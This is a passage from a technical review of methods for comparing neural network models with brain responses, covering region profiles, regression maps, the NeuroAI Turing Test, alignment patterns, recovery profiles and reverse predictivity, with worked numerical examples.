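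Neural Taskonomy sets non-significant scores to zero. A network with lower scores overall therefore has more zeros, which can change the shape of its profile. In some people, the network trained to estimate surface curvature had fewer than ten significant voxels, and its place in the tree depended on those few.

Cosine distances between profiles also tend to be small because most scores are positive. Two long lists of random numbers between 0 and 1 have a cosine of about 0.75, although they are unrelated. The effect is extreme when profiles are nearly flat. If one model scores 0.50, 0.51 and 0.49 in three regions, and another scores 0.50, 0.49 and 0.51, their cosine distance is only 0.0005. But their correlation is −1, because the first model is above its own average where the second is below its own, and vice versa.

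Correlation subtracts each profile's average before comparing shapes, so it makes small differences visible, along with noise. In the example, an error of 0.01 in the scores could have produced the whole pattern. *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (2026) uses both measures to compare profiles of language models with profiles derived from brains. It also compares each similarity with matched controls and with a ceiling based on how reliable the brain profiles are. Comparisons of vision models need the same precautions.

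### Condensing all the layers into one vector

A profile has one score per region, so researchers have to decide how to get that score from a network's several layers. Many use the best layer for each region. In the Neural Functional Alignment Space, proposed in March 2026, Yan and colleagues instead treat the layers as successive moments in a process and look for the part of the features that changes least from one layer to the next.

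For one stimulus, let x₁ to x_L be the feature vectors of the L layers. The method has four steps:

1. It subtracts an average over the layers, μ, from every vector.
2. It finds a single matrix A that approximately turns each centred vector into the next one, so that x₂ ≈ Ax₁, x₃ ≈ Ax₂ and so on. A network's layers actually apply different, nonlinear operations, so this is a simplification. Yan and colleagues justify it by pointing out that networks with skip connections change their features gradually.
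3. It breaks A into modes, which are patterns of features that A multiplies by a fixed number, the eigenvalue. A pattern with an eigenvalue of 0.5 halves at every layer, and one with 1.5 grows by half. The method keeps the mode φ whose eigenvalue has a size closest to 1.
4. It projects the average of all the layers, x̄, onto this mode and adds μ back:

z = (φᵀx̄ / ‖φ‖²) φ + μ

The vector z represents the stimulus in the rest of the analysis. This technique is called dynamic mode decomposition, but z depends less on the dynamics than the name suggests. The averages μ and x̄ differ only in whether they include the last layer, so they are usually close, and z is roughly the layer average with its component along φ counted twice. If both averages were (3, 4) and φ pointed along the first axis, z would be (6, 4). Yan and colleagues don't compare their results with those from a plain layer average,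 a comparison that would show whether finding the stable mode makes any difference.

Averaging also removes information about depth. Two networks could hold the same information in different layers and still have nearly the same z, though FactorTopy's maps would show the difference.

The encoding models described earlier then predict the responses of the 200 cortical regions from z, and their squared correlations are the network's coordinates.

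### Two distances and three datasets

The average cosine distance among the 45 models was 0.060 between models of different kinds (vision, audio and language) and 0.0004 between models of the same kind. These distances correspond to angles of about 20 degrees and 1.6 degrees. The models form three tight clusters, with a silhouette score of 0.995, where 1 means perfectly separated clusters.

The methods section confirms that the kind of model and the brain data changed together. Each kind had its own dataset:

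| Models | Brain data | What people did in the scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Vision | Algonauts 2021 | Watched short video clips |
| Audio | Narratives | Listened to spoken stories |
| Language | The Little Prince | Listened to an audiobook |

The participants also differed. *The Algonauts Project 2021 Challenge* (2021) has 10 participants and more than 1,000 clips. *The “Narratives” fMRI dataset for evaluating models of naturalistic language comprehension* has 345 participants and 27 stories. *Le Petit Prince multilingual naturalistic fMRI corpus* (Li, Bhattasali and colleagues, 2022) has 49 English, 28 French and 35 Chinese speakers, according to *Left-Right Asymmetry in Predicting Brain Activity From LLMs’ Representations*.

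Every vision model will score low in a region that hardly responds to video, whatever the model represents. The vision cluster could therefore lie apart from the others because watching clips activates different regions from listening to stories. Yan and colleagues report a permutation test with p < 0.001, but the test can't rule out this explanation, because shuffling the models' labels as vision, audio or language also shuffles which dataset they belong to.

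Existing data would allow a better test. People listened to stories in both Narratives and The Little Prince, and Narratives includes transcripts with the timing of every word. Researchers could score the audio and language models on both datasets. If the models still clustered by type, the space would reflect a difference between audio and language models. If they clustered by dataset, the current result would mostly reflect differences between the scans.

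The small distances within each kind matter more for comparing vision models. An average distance of 0.0004 means the profiles of two models of the same kind typically differ in shape by about 3% of their length. The paper gives no estimate of how far one model's profile would move if researchers refitted it on other people or other stimuli, so it isn't clear whether a difference this small is real. It also doesn't report whether vision models with similar training are closer together. The space hasn't yet been shown to separate CLIP from DINOv2, or any other pair of vision models.

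The fitting procedure might also have made the profiles alike. Yan and colleagues don't describe a separate set of stimuli for testing. If they calculated the scores on the same data used for fitting, overfitting could have raised all of them. For example, an ordinary regression fitted to 1,000 responses using 768 random features would reach an R² of about 0.77 on those same responses. Scores would then be similarly high in every region, making all the profiles nearly flat. Scores on held-out stimuli would show whether this happened.

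The paper describes each kind of model as a group by dividing the average score in a region by its standard deviation across models, then rescaling the result to between 0 and 1. This index favors consistent scores across models more than high ones. A region with an average of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.001 gets almost exactly 1, while a region with an average of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.15 gets only 0.88. The paper reports relatively high values in the limbic network for all three kinds of model and suggests that the models converge on systems for emotion and memory, but the same values could result if all the models predicted that network equally badly.

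### Vision and language models on the same scenes

*Shared Representations in Brains and Models Reveal a Two-Route Cortical Organization* (Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that vision and language models have different profiles. It compared 17 vision models and 14 language models with the same brain data, the responses of all eight NSD participants. The vision models received the photographs, and the language models received human-written captions of those photographs. The study used RSA in 180 regions per hemisphere and took the score of each model's best layer as the model's score for a region.

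They first measured how similarly different people's brains organised the scenes, and found two routes leading forward from early visual cortex. One runs along the underside of the brain towards regions that respond to scene layout, including the PPA. The other runs along the outer side and mainly distinguishes pictures with people or animals from those without. The regions along each route are ordered partly by which vision-model layers match them best, so the order doesn't show that signals travel in that direction.

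Vision models matched both routes, while language models mainly matched the lateral one, where they scored higher than vision models. In early visual areas and scene regions, the language models' scores were around zero or negative. A negative score means that pictures whose captions the language model represents similarly tended to produce dissimilar responses in that region. Both kinds of model were compared with the same people viewing the same pictures, so the difference can't be due to using different datasets.

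The difference may still depend on the choice of language models, which were all trained to predict the next word. Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla point out that other studies found matches in ventral regions using language models trained to judge whether sentences have similar meanings. The match in the lateral region also seems to depend on fairly simple information. It was already present in the language models' first layer, and its strength there almost perfectly predicted the strength it later reached (r = 0.97). A list of the things in the picture might therefore match this region nearly as well as a full caption.

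The results also depended on the pictures. About 65% of the scenes contained people or animals, and without those scenes, agreement between participants in the lateral region fell sharply. The two routes also appeared in BOLD5000, though less clearly, but not in THINGS, which shows single objects with little scenery or social content. A vision model's profile would presumably change with the pictures too.

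This study also suggests why vision models have such similar profiles. Across regions, their average score closely followed the agreement between people, with an R² of 0.94 for a simple curve relating the two. Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla interpret this as evidence that people and vision models organise scenes in partly the same way. But both the scores and the agreement are also higher where fMRI is more reliable. All vision models would then share a large part of their profile.

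Dividing each region's score by its noise ceiling before calculating distances would remove some of this shared part. The researchers argue that reliability can't explain everything, since it wouldn't produce two routes that respond to different content. However, their maps average over all the vision models, so the maps don't show how the models differ. Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026), in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, found that many different vision models scored similarly but often failed to reproduce a region's characteristic relations to other regions.

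### Comparing attention patterns without any images

*A Unified Geometric Space for Topological Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, October 2025) uses no pictures, so it avoids having to choose them. It places 151 transformers in a space with seven axes, one for each of seven large brain networks. Each network is a set of regions whose activity rises and falls together while people rest in the scanner. The seven include a visual network, two attention networks and the default mode network. The researchers derived them from scans of 1,042 people.

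The method compares how these networks and a transformer's attention are organised. The attention step in each layer has several heads, each with its own weights for mixing the tokens. These weights normally depend on the image. To remove the image, Chen and colleagues use only the position codes P, which tell the model where each patch is:

A = softmax(PW_Q(PW_K)ᵀ / √d)

Here W_Q and W_K are the head's learned weights, and d is the number of dimensions per head. The result is a table of connection strengths between image positions. The researchers summarise it with five numbers, including how strongly it divides into separate groups and the average number of steps between two positions. They calculate the same five numbers for the connections within each brain network. A head's coordinate on the "visual" axis is the cosine between its five numbers and those of the visual network.

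These coordinates mean something very different from prediction scores. A high visual coordinate indicates that the connections between image positions have similar overall statistics to the connections between parts of the visual network. The head may still be unable to predict activity in that network, and it may not even process images, since a language model's head can score highly too. Chen and colleagues warn that two systems can have identical statistics and perform completely different computations.

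The seven axes are also far from independent, because all seven are cosines calculated from the same five numbers, three of which are strongly correlated with one another. Two dimensions account for 96% of the variation among the 62,480 heads, and the first alone accounts for 83%. A head's position in the space therefore mostly reflects how similar it is to brain networks in general.

Its placement of vision models doesn't match their prediction scores. MAE's heads are in the group with the lowest similarity, and DINOv2 is lower than both its predecessor and its successor. But in FactorTopy's results, the largest MAE predicted the brain as well as the largest CLIP did. Chen and colleagues suggest that MAE and DINOv2 concentrate on local detail because of how they were trained. This would affect the pattern of connections but not necessarily make the features worse at predicting brain responses.

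Across 30 vision models, the correlation between overall similarity and accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs was 0.27, which wasn't statistically significant. Overall similarity adds up a value for every head, so it depends on how many heads a model has as well as on how they are organised. An average over heads would be easier to compare between small and large models.

Fine-tuning hardly changed the models' positions in this space, whereas in the FactorTopy experiment, fine-tuning DINOv2 on satellite images lowered its brain prediction score by 36%. The two studies used different models and tasks, but their results are compatible because fine-tuning can change what a network's features represent while leaving the position-based part of its attention almost the same. A comparison based only on that part would miss the change.

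## Whether the brain can tell apart models that differ

A brain-based reference can help compare models only if it distinguishes models that differ. In several large studies, however, very different networks predicted responses in visual cortex about equally well. One reason is that the regression used for these predictions can reshape almost any rich set of features to fit the same responses. Researchers have proposed several stricter comparisons, and some of them distinguish models that have similar scores on ordinary prediction.

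### Different networks, similar scores

*Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well* (Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues, 2021) compared nine ImageNet classifiers with 8 to 201 layers and 1.24 million to 138 million adjustable weights. The brain data came from 24 people who viewed 62 pictures of faces, objects and places. The researchers used RSA with an extra fitting step. They reduced each layer to 100 components, then weighted the components and layers so that the network's distances between pictures matched those in human inferior temporal cortex (IT), the high-level part of the ventral pathway. They tested the fit on other pictures and other people.

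Weighting the components raised the average share of explainable variance from about 20% to 48%. It also made the networks more alike. Before weighting, 8 of the 36 pairs of networks differed by more than people differed from one another, and afterwards none did. In V1, the number of such pairs fell from 10 to none. Neither a network's depth nor its accuracy at naming objects was significantly related to its score. Comparing the networks with people was a generous test of similarity, though, because the differences between people included a lot of measurement noise.

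Larger comparisons had similar results. Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2021), in *What can 5.17 billion regression fits tell us about artificial models*, tested 72 networks on 16 visual regions. Even large differences in architecture, such as having no convolution, barely changed the scores. The training task had a clearer effect, and classifiers and self-supervised networks did relatively well. The team later ran controlled comparisons among 224 models in *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation* (2024). Höfling and colleagues summarise the results as showing that very different architectures again reached similar scores, and that the variety of a network's training images had the most consistent influence.

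Höfling and colleagues tested 47 models in 2026, using ten people's brain responses to three-second video clips. The participants saw 1,000 clips three times each for fitting and another 102 clips ten times each for testing. V-JEPA 2, a self-supervised video model, had the highest overall scores. VGGT, a network that reconstructs the three-dimensional layout of a scene, and two versions of CLIP were close behind. In most of the 19 regions, several models counted as "effectively equivalent" to the best one.

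The table gives RSA scores for three of the top models, each divided by the average score when one person's responses are used in place of the model's. V6 is part of the dorsal pathway, and LO2 is on the outer side of the brain.

| Model | V1 | V4 | V6 | LO2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2, largest version | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.34 |
| CLIP, convolutional | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| VGGT | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.43 |

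CLIP and VGGT are hard to tell apart here, although CLIP learned from captions and VGGT from geometry. V-JEPA 2 has a clearly different region profile, with a much higher score in V6. This may be because it processes the whole clip at once, whereas the researchers ran CLIP on one frame at a time and averaged the results. The 26 networks trained on the Taskonomy tasks consistently scored lower than the top group, so the difficulty is mainly in telling good models apart.

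The test for equivalence may also have missed real differences. It counts a model as equivalent if its average score lies within the 95% confidence interval of the best model's average. That interval is wide if some people's data are much noisier than others', even though the noise lowers every model's score in the same people. Suppose one model beats another by 0.01 in all ten people, while scores range from 0.1 to 0.3 between people. The test would count the two as equivalent, but if they were equal, one of them would win in all ten people in only about 1 in 512 experiments. Comparing the models person by person would detect such a difference. A difference of 0.01 may not be worth detecting, though, since both models leave most of the response unexplained.

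### How a linear map evens out the scores

Suppose the features of network 2 are a reversible linear mix of those of network 1, so that X₂ = X₁A. Whatever weights w a regression finds for network 1, the weights A⁻¹w give exactly the same predictions from network 2:

X₂(A⁻¹w) = X₁AA⁻¹w = X₁w

Without a penalty on large weights, the two networks must therefore get the same score. This lets a regression translate between models that store the same edge and face information in different ways. But A can also change how strongly a network represents each feature. Storrs and colleagues give the example of two networks that both detect edges at every angle, where one spreads its units evenly across angles and the other devotes most of them to a single angle. The two networks would differ in which images they represent as similar, yet a regression could predict V1 equally well from either.

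Ridge regression should favour the network that represents the relevant feature strongly, because a weak feature needs a large weight, but in practice the choice of penalty can cancel this advantage. Suppose a voxel's response is exactly the face content f, with Σf² = 10. One network stores f and another stores f/10.

| Network | Penalty λ | Weight | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stores f | 10 | 10/(10 + 10) = 0.5 | 0.5f |
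| Stores f/10 | 10 | 1/(0.1 + 10) = 0.099 | 0.01f |
| Stores f/10 | 0.1 | 1/(0.1 + 0.1) = 5 | 0.5f |

With the same penalty λ, the second network does far worse. But researchers usually choose λ separately for each network and voxel, and a smaller λ for the second network removes the difference in this example. With a real voxel, some of the difference would remain, because the voxel depends on many features of different strengths and no single λ suits them all.

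A network can also predict brain responses well from a small share of its features, so with enough data, adding a thousand features unrelated to the brain wouldn't lower its score.

The brain data make the test even easier, because only a few patterns of activity are strong enough to affect the score much. Nakamura and colleagues looked for patterns in V1 to V4 that they could reliably predict from one set of repeats to another. On average, three patterns per region made up 88.6% of the total, weighted by how consistently they appeared. Gauthaman and colleagues detected many more dimensions in the same dataset, but most had little variance. A network can therefore get a good score by predicting the few strongest patterns, whatever else it represents.

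### When the best-fitting model is the wrong one

One way to check a method of comparison is to generate data from a known model and see whether the method picks that model out. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, did this with 20 vision models and the odd-one-out task, in which people choose the least similar of three images. Their procedure had four steps:

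1. They fitted a linear transformation of each model's features to about 4.5 million human choices. If S is the similarity of two images after the transformation, the model picks image a as the odd one out with probability

   p(a) = exp(S_bc/T) / [exp(S_ab/T) + exp(S_ac/T) + exp(S_bc/T)]

T controls how random the choices are. If b and c have a similarity of 2, the other two pairs have a similarity of 1, and T is 1, then p(a) is 0.58. The researchers adjusted T until the model was as variable as people. A person agrees with the majority of other people 67.8% of the time on this task. The researchers then used one of the fitted models to generate artificial choices, refitted all 20 models from scratch to those choices, and checked which one best predicted choices about new images.

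In the simulations, the model that generated the data should rank first. With a few thousand choices, it did so less than 20% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. With 100,000 choices it ranked first less than half the time, and even with 4.2 million it did so just under 80% of the time.

The errors were systematic, with a convolutional version of CLIP repeatedly matching best on data that other models had generated. Differences in the number of features don't fully explain this, since reducing every model to 500 components didn't help. Identifying just the type of model was also hard. With ten more models in the comparison, the best-matching model had the right kind of training objective 73.7% of the time and the right kind of architecture 70.3% of the time.

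Less flexible fits identified the source more often but predicted human choices less well. This trade-off is awkward for a brain-based reference, because comparing different networks depends on a flexible map.

Avitan and Golan warn that their figures don't carry over to brain data. A choice among three images provides very little information, whereas a scan records thousands of continuous values. *System identification of neural systems* ran a closer test by using a network's activations in place of a brain's. According to Avitan and Golan, linear regression identified most but not all of the networks, and those activations had no noise. Real comparisons have the further problem that none of the candidates is the true model of the brain.

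### Using another brain as the standard

Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, propose that a model should count as brain-like only if it differs from a brain no more than one brain differs from another. Their NeuroAI Turing Test applies this standard to both behaviour and internal activity. For internal activity, researchers choose any measure of distance M and calculate two sets of values:

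- between brains: M(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) for every pair of people or animals i and j
- between the model and brains: M(X_m, Xᵢ) for every person or animal i

The model passes if a statistical test finds no significant difference between the two sets and the distances from the model aren't systematically larger.

By this standard, some familiar benchmarks leave models little room to improve. Feather and colleagues report that models reach about 90% of the brain-to-brain score for monkey IT and for human fMRI responses to natural images, but fall far short in a frontal region of the monkey brain. In the video study, the best models matched or beat the brain-to-brain score in almost every region with linear regression, but not with RSA.

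A model can predict a person's brain responses better than another person's brain does without being more brain-like, because the other brain's measurements are noisy and the model's features aren't. If two people's voxels have exactly the same true response and a typical noise ceiling of 36% of variance, one person's measurements predict the other's with a correlation of only 0.36, because both are noisy. A model that matched the true response perfectly would score 0.60, and a model whose predictions correlated only 0.60 with the true response would score 0.36, the same as the other brain. Combining many voxels averages out some of the noise, so the other brain's actual disadvantage is smaller.

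Feather and colleagues therefore correct both sets of scores for noise. Höfling and colleagues instead averaged the responses of nine people at a time before using them as the predictor, and the resulting standard was substantially higher than the one based on pairs.

The test becomes too easy when the data are poor. With few participants and noisy scans, a statistical test may miss a real difference. Feather and colleagues consider this a fault of the dataset, and take many models passing a benchmark as a sign that researchers need harder images or more measurements. This is a reasonable answer for deciding when a model is good enough. It helps less with comparing models, because two models that both pass may still differ from each other.

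### Choosing a map that works between brains

Comparing one brain with another can also guide the choice of map. In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) define the inter-animal transform class as the strictest set of functions that still predicts one brain from another as accurately as possible. If people's responses differ by a rotation, for example, a map that could only pair up single voxels would be too strict, and a deep network would be more flexible than necessary. Researchers would then use the same class to compare models with brains.

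To judge a candidate class, the team checks whether it makes the same area look alike in different brains while keeping different areas apart. For the responses of one area in one brain, let a be the average dissimilarity to the same area in other brains, and b the average dissimilarity to other areas. The score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

If a flexible map gives a = 0.4 and b = 0.7, the score is 0.43. If a stricter map gives a = 0.8 and b = 0.9, the score is 0.11. The stricter map scores lower because it fails to match an area to the same area in another brain.

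Ordinary ridge regression was the best candidate map on NSD, beating sparse regression, which uses only a few voxels at a time, and soft matching, which pairs voxels nearly one to one. In recordings from 31 mice, a map that also accounted for how neurons turn their input into firing did better than ridge regression. Accounting for this made no noticeable difference in human fMRI, perhaps because voxels are too coarse.

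Thobani and colleagues conclude that a map can predict accurately and still tell mechanisms apart. Their result is consistent with the trade-off in the odd-one-out simulations. V1 and high-level visual cortex differ much more than two well-trained vision models do, so a map can distinguish the two areas and still fail to distinguish the models.

Predicting in both directions, from model to brain and from brain to model, changed the comparison between models. Researchers can predict brain A from brain B and B from A, so the team argues that a model should predict the brain and be predictable from it. Suppose a region responds to edges (e) and faces (f). A model that stores (e, f) and one that stores (e, f, t), where t is an unrelated texture, predict the region equally well. In the other direction, the region predicts both features of the first model but only two of the three in the second.

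Thobani and colleagues used this approach on a family of networks trained to place units with similar responses near each other, as in the cortex. Predicting the networks from the brain separated them, whereas predicting the brain from the networks hardly did. Networks with a moderate reward for this layout scored best, and earlier work had also found that they matched the brain's organisation best. Two-way prediction also separated two convolutional networks and two transformers better than soft matching did.

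Low reverse scores are harder to interpret because a scanner may miss a feature that the brain has. The texture t could be absent from the region or too fine for voxels to show. The researchers acknowledge that recording only some of the neurons could affect scores in the reverse direction. A larger gap between models also isn't necessarily more accurate.

### A region's relations to other regions

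A network layer that predicts V1 well might predict every other region just as well. In a brain, by contrast, V1 predicts its neighbour V2 much better than it predicts distant regions. Höfling and colleagues use this difference in what they call alignment pattern analysis:

1. They use one person's responses in a region, such as V1, to predict another person's responses in each of the 19 regions. The 19 scores are V1's alignment pattern.
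2. They average the pattern over pairs of people to get a reference.
3. For each model, they take the layer that best matches V1 and calculate its scores in the same 19 regions. This is a region profile for one layer.
4. They correlate the layer's scores with the reference.

Here is a made-up example with four regions.

| Source | V1 | V2 | V4 | V6 | Correlation with the brain's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
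| V1 in another brain | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 | – |
| Layer of model A | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Layer of model B | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.55 | −0.77 |

Both layers score 0.50 in V1, so they would tie in an ordinary comparison, but only model A reproduces V1's relations to the other regions. As with whole-model profiles, the correlation ignores the overall level of the scores and can exaggerate small differences, such as those among model B's nearly equal scores.

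The patterns were consistent across people and different for each region. They also resembled the brain's wiring, as estimated from scans of nerve fibres in 1,065 other people. This resemblance was above chance in only six of the 19 regions, including V1 to V3, so it supports the patterns in early areas more than those in later ones.

No model matched a region's pattern as well as another brain did. Models with the highest ordinary scores often matched it poorly, especially the V-JEPA 2 family, which did so for most regions. Höfling and colleagues then counted only models that were equivalent to the best one on both measures. This left far fewer candidates for most regions and ruled out V-JEPA 2 for most of them.

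These results show that brain data can reveal differences between models with tied scores. How to interpret those differences depends on what researchers want from a model. A layer that predicts every region well is a poor model of V1, but it could be an excellent tool for predicting brain activity. In a reference space, its flat profile across regions means only that the layer mixes information that the brain keeps in different regions.

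### Which response dimensions a model recovers

Alignment patterns compare regions with each other. Within a single region, two models could have the same average score but predict different parts of the response. In May 2026, Nakamura and colleagues introduced recovery profiles, which are designed to show such differences.

The method treats a region's response to an image as a point in a space with one axis per voxel. A direction in this space is a pattern across voxels, such as "voxel 1 up, voxel 2 unchanged". To find the reliable directions, the method randomly splits the repeats of each image into two halves and predicts each half from the other, and it does this 20 times. Directions that appear consistently form the reference, and each direction uⱼ has a weight ωⱼ that measures how consistently it appears.

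They then predict the region's responses from a source, which can be a model or another person's brain. The predictions vary only along certain directions, which form the columns of a matrix Q. The coverage of a reference direction is

DirCovⱼ = ‖Qᵀuⱼ‖²

It is 1 if the predictions can vary fully along that direction and 0 if they can't vary along it at all. The recovery profile is the weighted average over the first k directions, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on:

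TopKCovₖ = (ω₁DirCov₁ + … + ωₖDirCovₖ) / (ω₁ + … + ωₖ)

Suppose a region has two voxels with unrelated responses. The first reference direction is voxel 1, with a weight of 0.9, and the second is voxel 2, with a weight of 0.3. The predictions of each model below vary along a single direction.

| Model | Direction Q | Accuracy in voxels 1 and 2 | Average accuracy | Coverage, k = 1 | Coverage, k = 2 |
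|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.60, 0 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.75 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0, 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.25 |
| C | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.34, 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.57 |

For model C, the coverages of the two directions are 0.8² = 0.64 and 0.6² = 0.36, so the value at k = 2 is (0.9 × 0.64 + 0.3 × 0.36)/1.2 = 0.57. The three models have the same average accuracy but different recovery profiles.

Coverage shows which directions the predictions include, not how accurate those predictions are. If model A's accuracy in voxel 1 fell from 0.60 to 0.10, its coverage would still be 1 as long as its predictions varied along that voxel. Nakamura and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the profile with the prediction score.

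They applied the method to V1 to V4 in all eight NSD participants. When the source was another person's brain, average coverage was 0.959 for the first direction and fell to 0.868 over the first ten. People therefore share the most reliable directions almost completely and the weaker ones somewhat less. Unlike a single brain-to-brain score, these figures give a standard for models that varies by direction.

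The main test compared trained and untrained versions of four networks (two ResNets, VGG-16 and a vision transformer). In 29 cases, the two versions had prediction scores within 0.01 of each other. In 23 of these, the difference between their profiles was larger than for 90% of the pairs of brains with similarly close scores. The trained version had higher coverage in 21 of the 23, and the untrained version in the other two.

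However, trained and untrained networks rarely had nearly equal scores. Their scores differed by more than 0.01 in 419 of the study's 448 comparisons, one for each combination of network, person, hemisphere and part of a visual area. Storrs and colleagues also found a large gap in IT, where fitted networks explained 48% of the explainable variance with training and 21% without it. Ordinary prediction scores therefore usually differ between trained and untrained networks, which supports using a linear map at all.

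Trained networks still had higher coverage when the researchers gave every source the same number of directions, so the difference wasn't only due to more complex fits. But an untrained transformer did surprisingly well on a second set of artificial images, so the profile also depends on the image set. The method's main test was also fairly easy, since a trained and an untrained network differ far more than CLIP and DINOv2 do. Because the directions have no names, a profile can show that a model misses part of V4's response, but not what that part represents.

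### Whether the models have really converged

Different models may match the brain about equally well because the models really are similar, in which case their similar scores wouldn't mean the comparison is faulty. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2025) provides the best support for this view. It found that networks with different designs and training share a set of features, and that these shared features match the brain best. Storrs and colleagues similarly suggest that what their nine networks have in common matters more than how they differ.

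Fitting creates some of the similarity between models, so real convergence can't explain all of it. The nine networks differed more before Storrs and colleagues weighted the networks' components than afterwards. In the odd-one-out simulations, the models that changed most during fitting were also among the hardest to recover. Alignment patterns and reverse prediction both revealed differences between models that had tied on forward prediction.

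Convergence could also look more complete than it is. *Representation Biases* describes how networks tend to represent some features much more strongly than others, for instance because those features are simpler or more common in the training data. Comparisons that give more weight to strong features could then miss differences in weak ones, even if a network relies on the weak ones for its task. Höfling and colleagues similarly suggest that networks and people may share general-purpose features that suit natural images but differ in how they use them.

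The most likely explanation is therefore that good vision models share the features that dominate fMRI responses but differ in others that barely affect the usual scores. Researchers could test this by comparing the models' predictions with each other as well as with the brain. Two models that each explain half of the explainable variance in a region might explain the same half or different halves. If their predictions for new images are nearly identical, the models have converged as far as that region is concerned; otherwise, they differ despite having equal scores.

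The choice of images matters for this test because models are likely to agree on photographs similar to those used for fitting. Avitan and Golan recommend unfamiliar kinds of images, and images chosen because the models disagree about them. Researchers can compare the models' predictions without scanning anyone, but they would need a scan to find out which model predicts the brain's responses correctly.

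## What a comparison through the brain leaves out

A map from a model's features to brain responses keeps only the features that help predict those responses. Two models that predict the responses equally well may therefore differ in features that the map drops, and these differences can affect the models' behavior.

### Features that the map sends to zero

Write an image's features as a row of numbers x, so that its predicted responses are xW + b. Suppose the features change by an amount n for which nW = 0. Then

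(x + n)W + b = xW + nW + b = xW + b

The model's features have changed, but its position in the brain-based space hasn't.

In the earlier example with edges and faces, model A stored (e + f, e − f) and model B stored (f, e). Model B could also store a third feature, s, which is 1 if the photograph has a watermark and 0 otherwise. If no voxel responds to watermarks, and watermarks are equally common in all kinds of picture, the regression gives s a weight of zero for both voxels.

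| Image | Model A | Model B | Either model, mapped to (edge voxel, face voxel) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face, no watermark | (1, −1) | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Face with a watermark | (1, −1) | (1, 0, 1) | (0, 1) |

The two models have the same coordinates for every image and the same score in every voxel. But suppose a company uses them to find faces it needs to blur, and model B has learned to skip any picture with a watermark. Model B will miss the second face, and the company could not have predicted this from the brain-based comparison.

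If watermarks and faces tend to occur together, s still gets some weight. Suppose f and s are scaled to the same variance and have a correlation of 0.5, and a voxel responds only to f. Ridge regression with a penalty of half the number of images gives f a weight of 0.625 and s a weight of 0.125. The watermark therefore slightly raises the predicted face response, as if it were weak evidence of a face.

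The number of directions that the map sends to exactly zero depends on the fit. Ridge weights are combinations of the feature lists of the images used for fitting, so with 150,528 features and 9,000 images, at least 141,528 independent directions have no effect on any prediction. The model's features may hardly vary along these directions for ordinary photographs but vary a lot for an unusual one. With 768 features and 10,000 voxels, the map may send no direction to exactly zero, but a very small weight has almost the same effect. If s had a weight of 0.01 in the edge voxel, the mapped cosine between the two face images would still be 0.99995.

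Features with an obvious counterpart in the brain can also be unnecessary to the fit. *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity* (2026) examined network units that respond selectively to faces, bodies or scenes. The researchers fitted encoding models for the FFA, EBA and PPA without these units, then with only these units. They conclude that the units are neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting the regions' responses. We may therefore learn little about a model's face units from its FFA score.

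### Predicting the model from the brain

Predicting a model's units from brain responses gives an idea of how much a comparison through the brain leaves out. Muzellec and Kar (2025) did this in *Reverse Predictivity*, using recordings from macaque IT. The monkeys viewed 1,320 images of ten objects, including a bear, a chair and a face, against various backgrounds. According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), the study also used 300 images of the same objects in other styles, such as outlines and drawings.

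The models that predicted responses in the monkeys' inferior temporal (IT) cortex well explained about 50% of the variance, but many of these models' units could not be predicted from the IT responses. Prediction between two monkeys worked about equally well in both directions. Muzellec and Kar conclude that the models have features that the monkeys' IT cortex lacks.

They call the predictable units "common" and the unpredictable ones "unique", and report that the common units are more relevant to behaviour. *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025), a conference version, describes the behavioural test, which used 288 recording sites in two macaques and 45 tasks, one for each pair of the ten objects. Eighty people did the tasks too. The 10% of model units with the highest explained variance predicted people's and monkeys' performance better than the lowest 10% did. This held for a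 vision transformer and three convolutional networks.

This test shows which units help to predict primate behaviour, but the model's own behaviour may depend on other units. Model B's watermark feature would be a unique unit and useless for predicting a person's choices, yet it determines which faces the company fails to blur. In York University's announcement, Kar interprets the result to mean that current systems solve visual tasks partly with strategies that the brain may not use.

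For an average reverse score, Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give 12% for one network. They trained it with SimCLR, which learns from altered copies of images much as MoCo v3 does, and used macaque IT responses to 3,200 images at 168 sites. They combine the forward score F and the reverse score R into one index:

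2FR / (F + R)

The index was about 20% for this network, which implies a forward score of about 60%. The neurons therefore predicted the model about a fifth as well as the model predicted the neurons.

Kostousov and colleagues then trained further versions with a penalty that made the variance of the features fall off faster from one dimension to the next. This raised the reverse score to as much as 29% and the index to 31%. They describe the loss of forward prediction as modest, but these two figures imply that the forward score fell to about 33%. The features also varied along fewer dimensions. A model can thus get a higher reverse score by representing less, without representing anything new that the brain also represents.

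Some of the asymmetry may arise because a network layer can supply thousands of units to predict one neuron, while the monkeys supply only a few hundred sites to predict one unit. Prediction between monkeys doesn't test this, because neither animal has thousands of recorded sites. A fairer control would limit the model to as many units as there are sites. The 12% is therefore better read as the share of the model that can be predicted from these recordings than as the share that exists in the brain.

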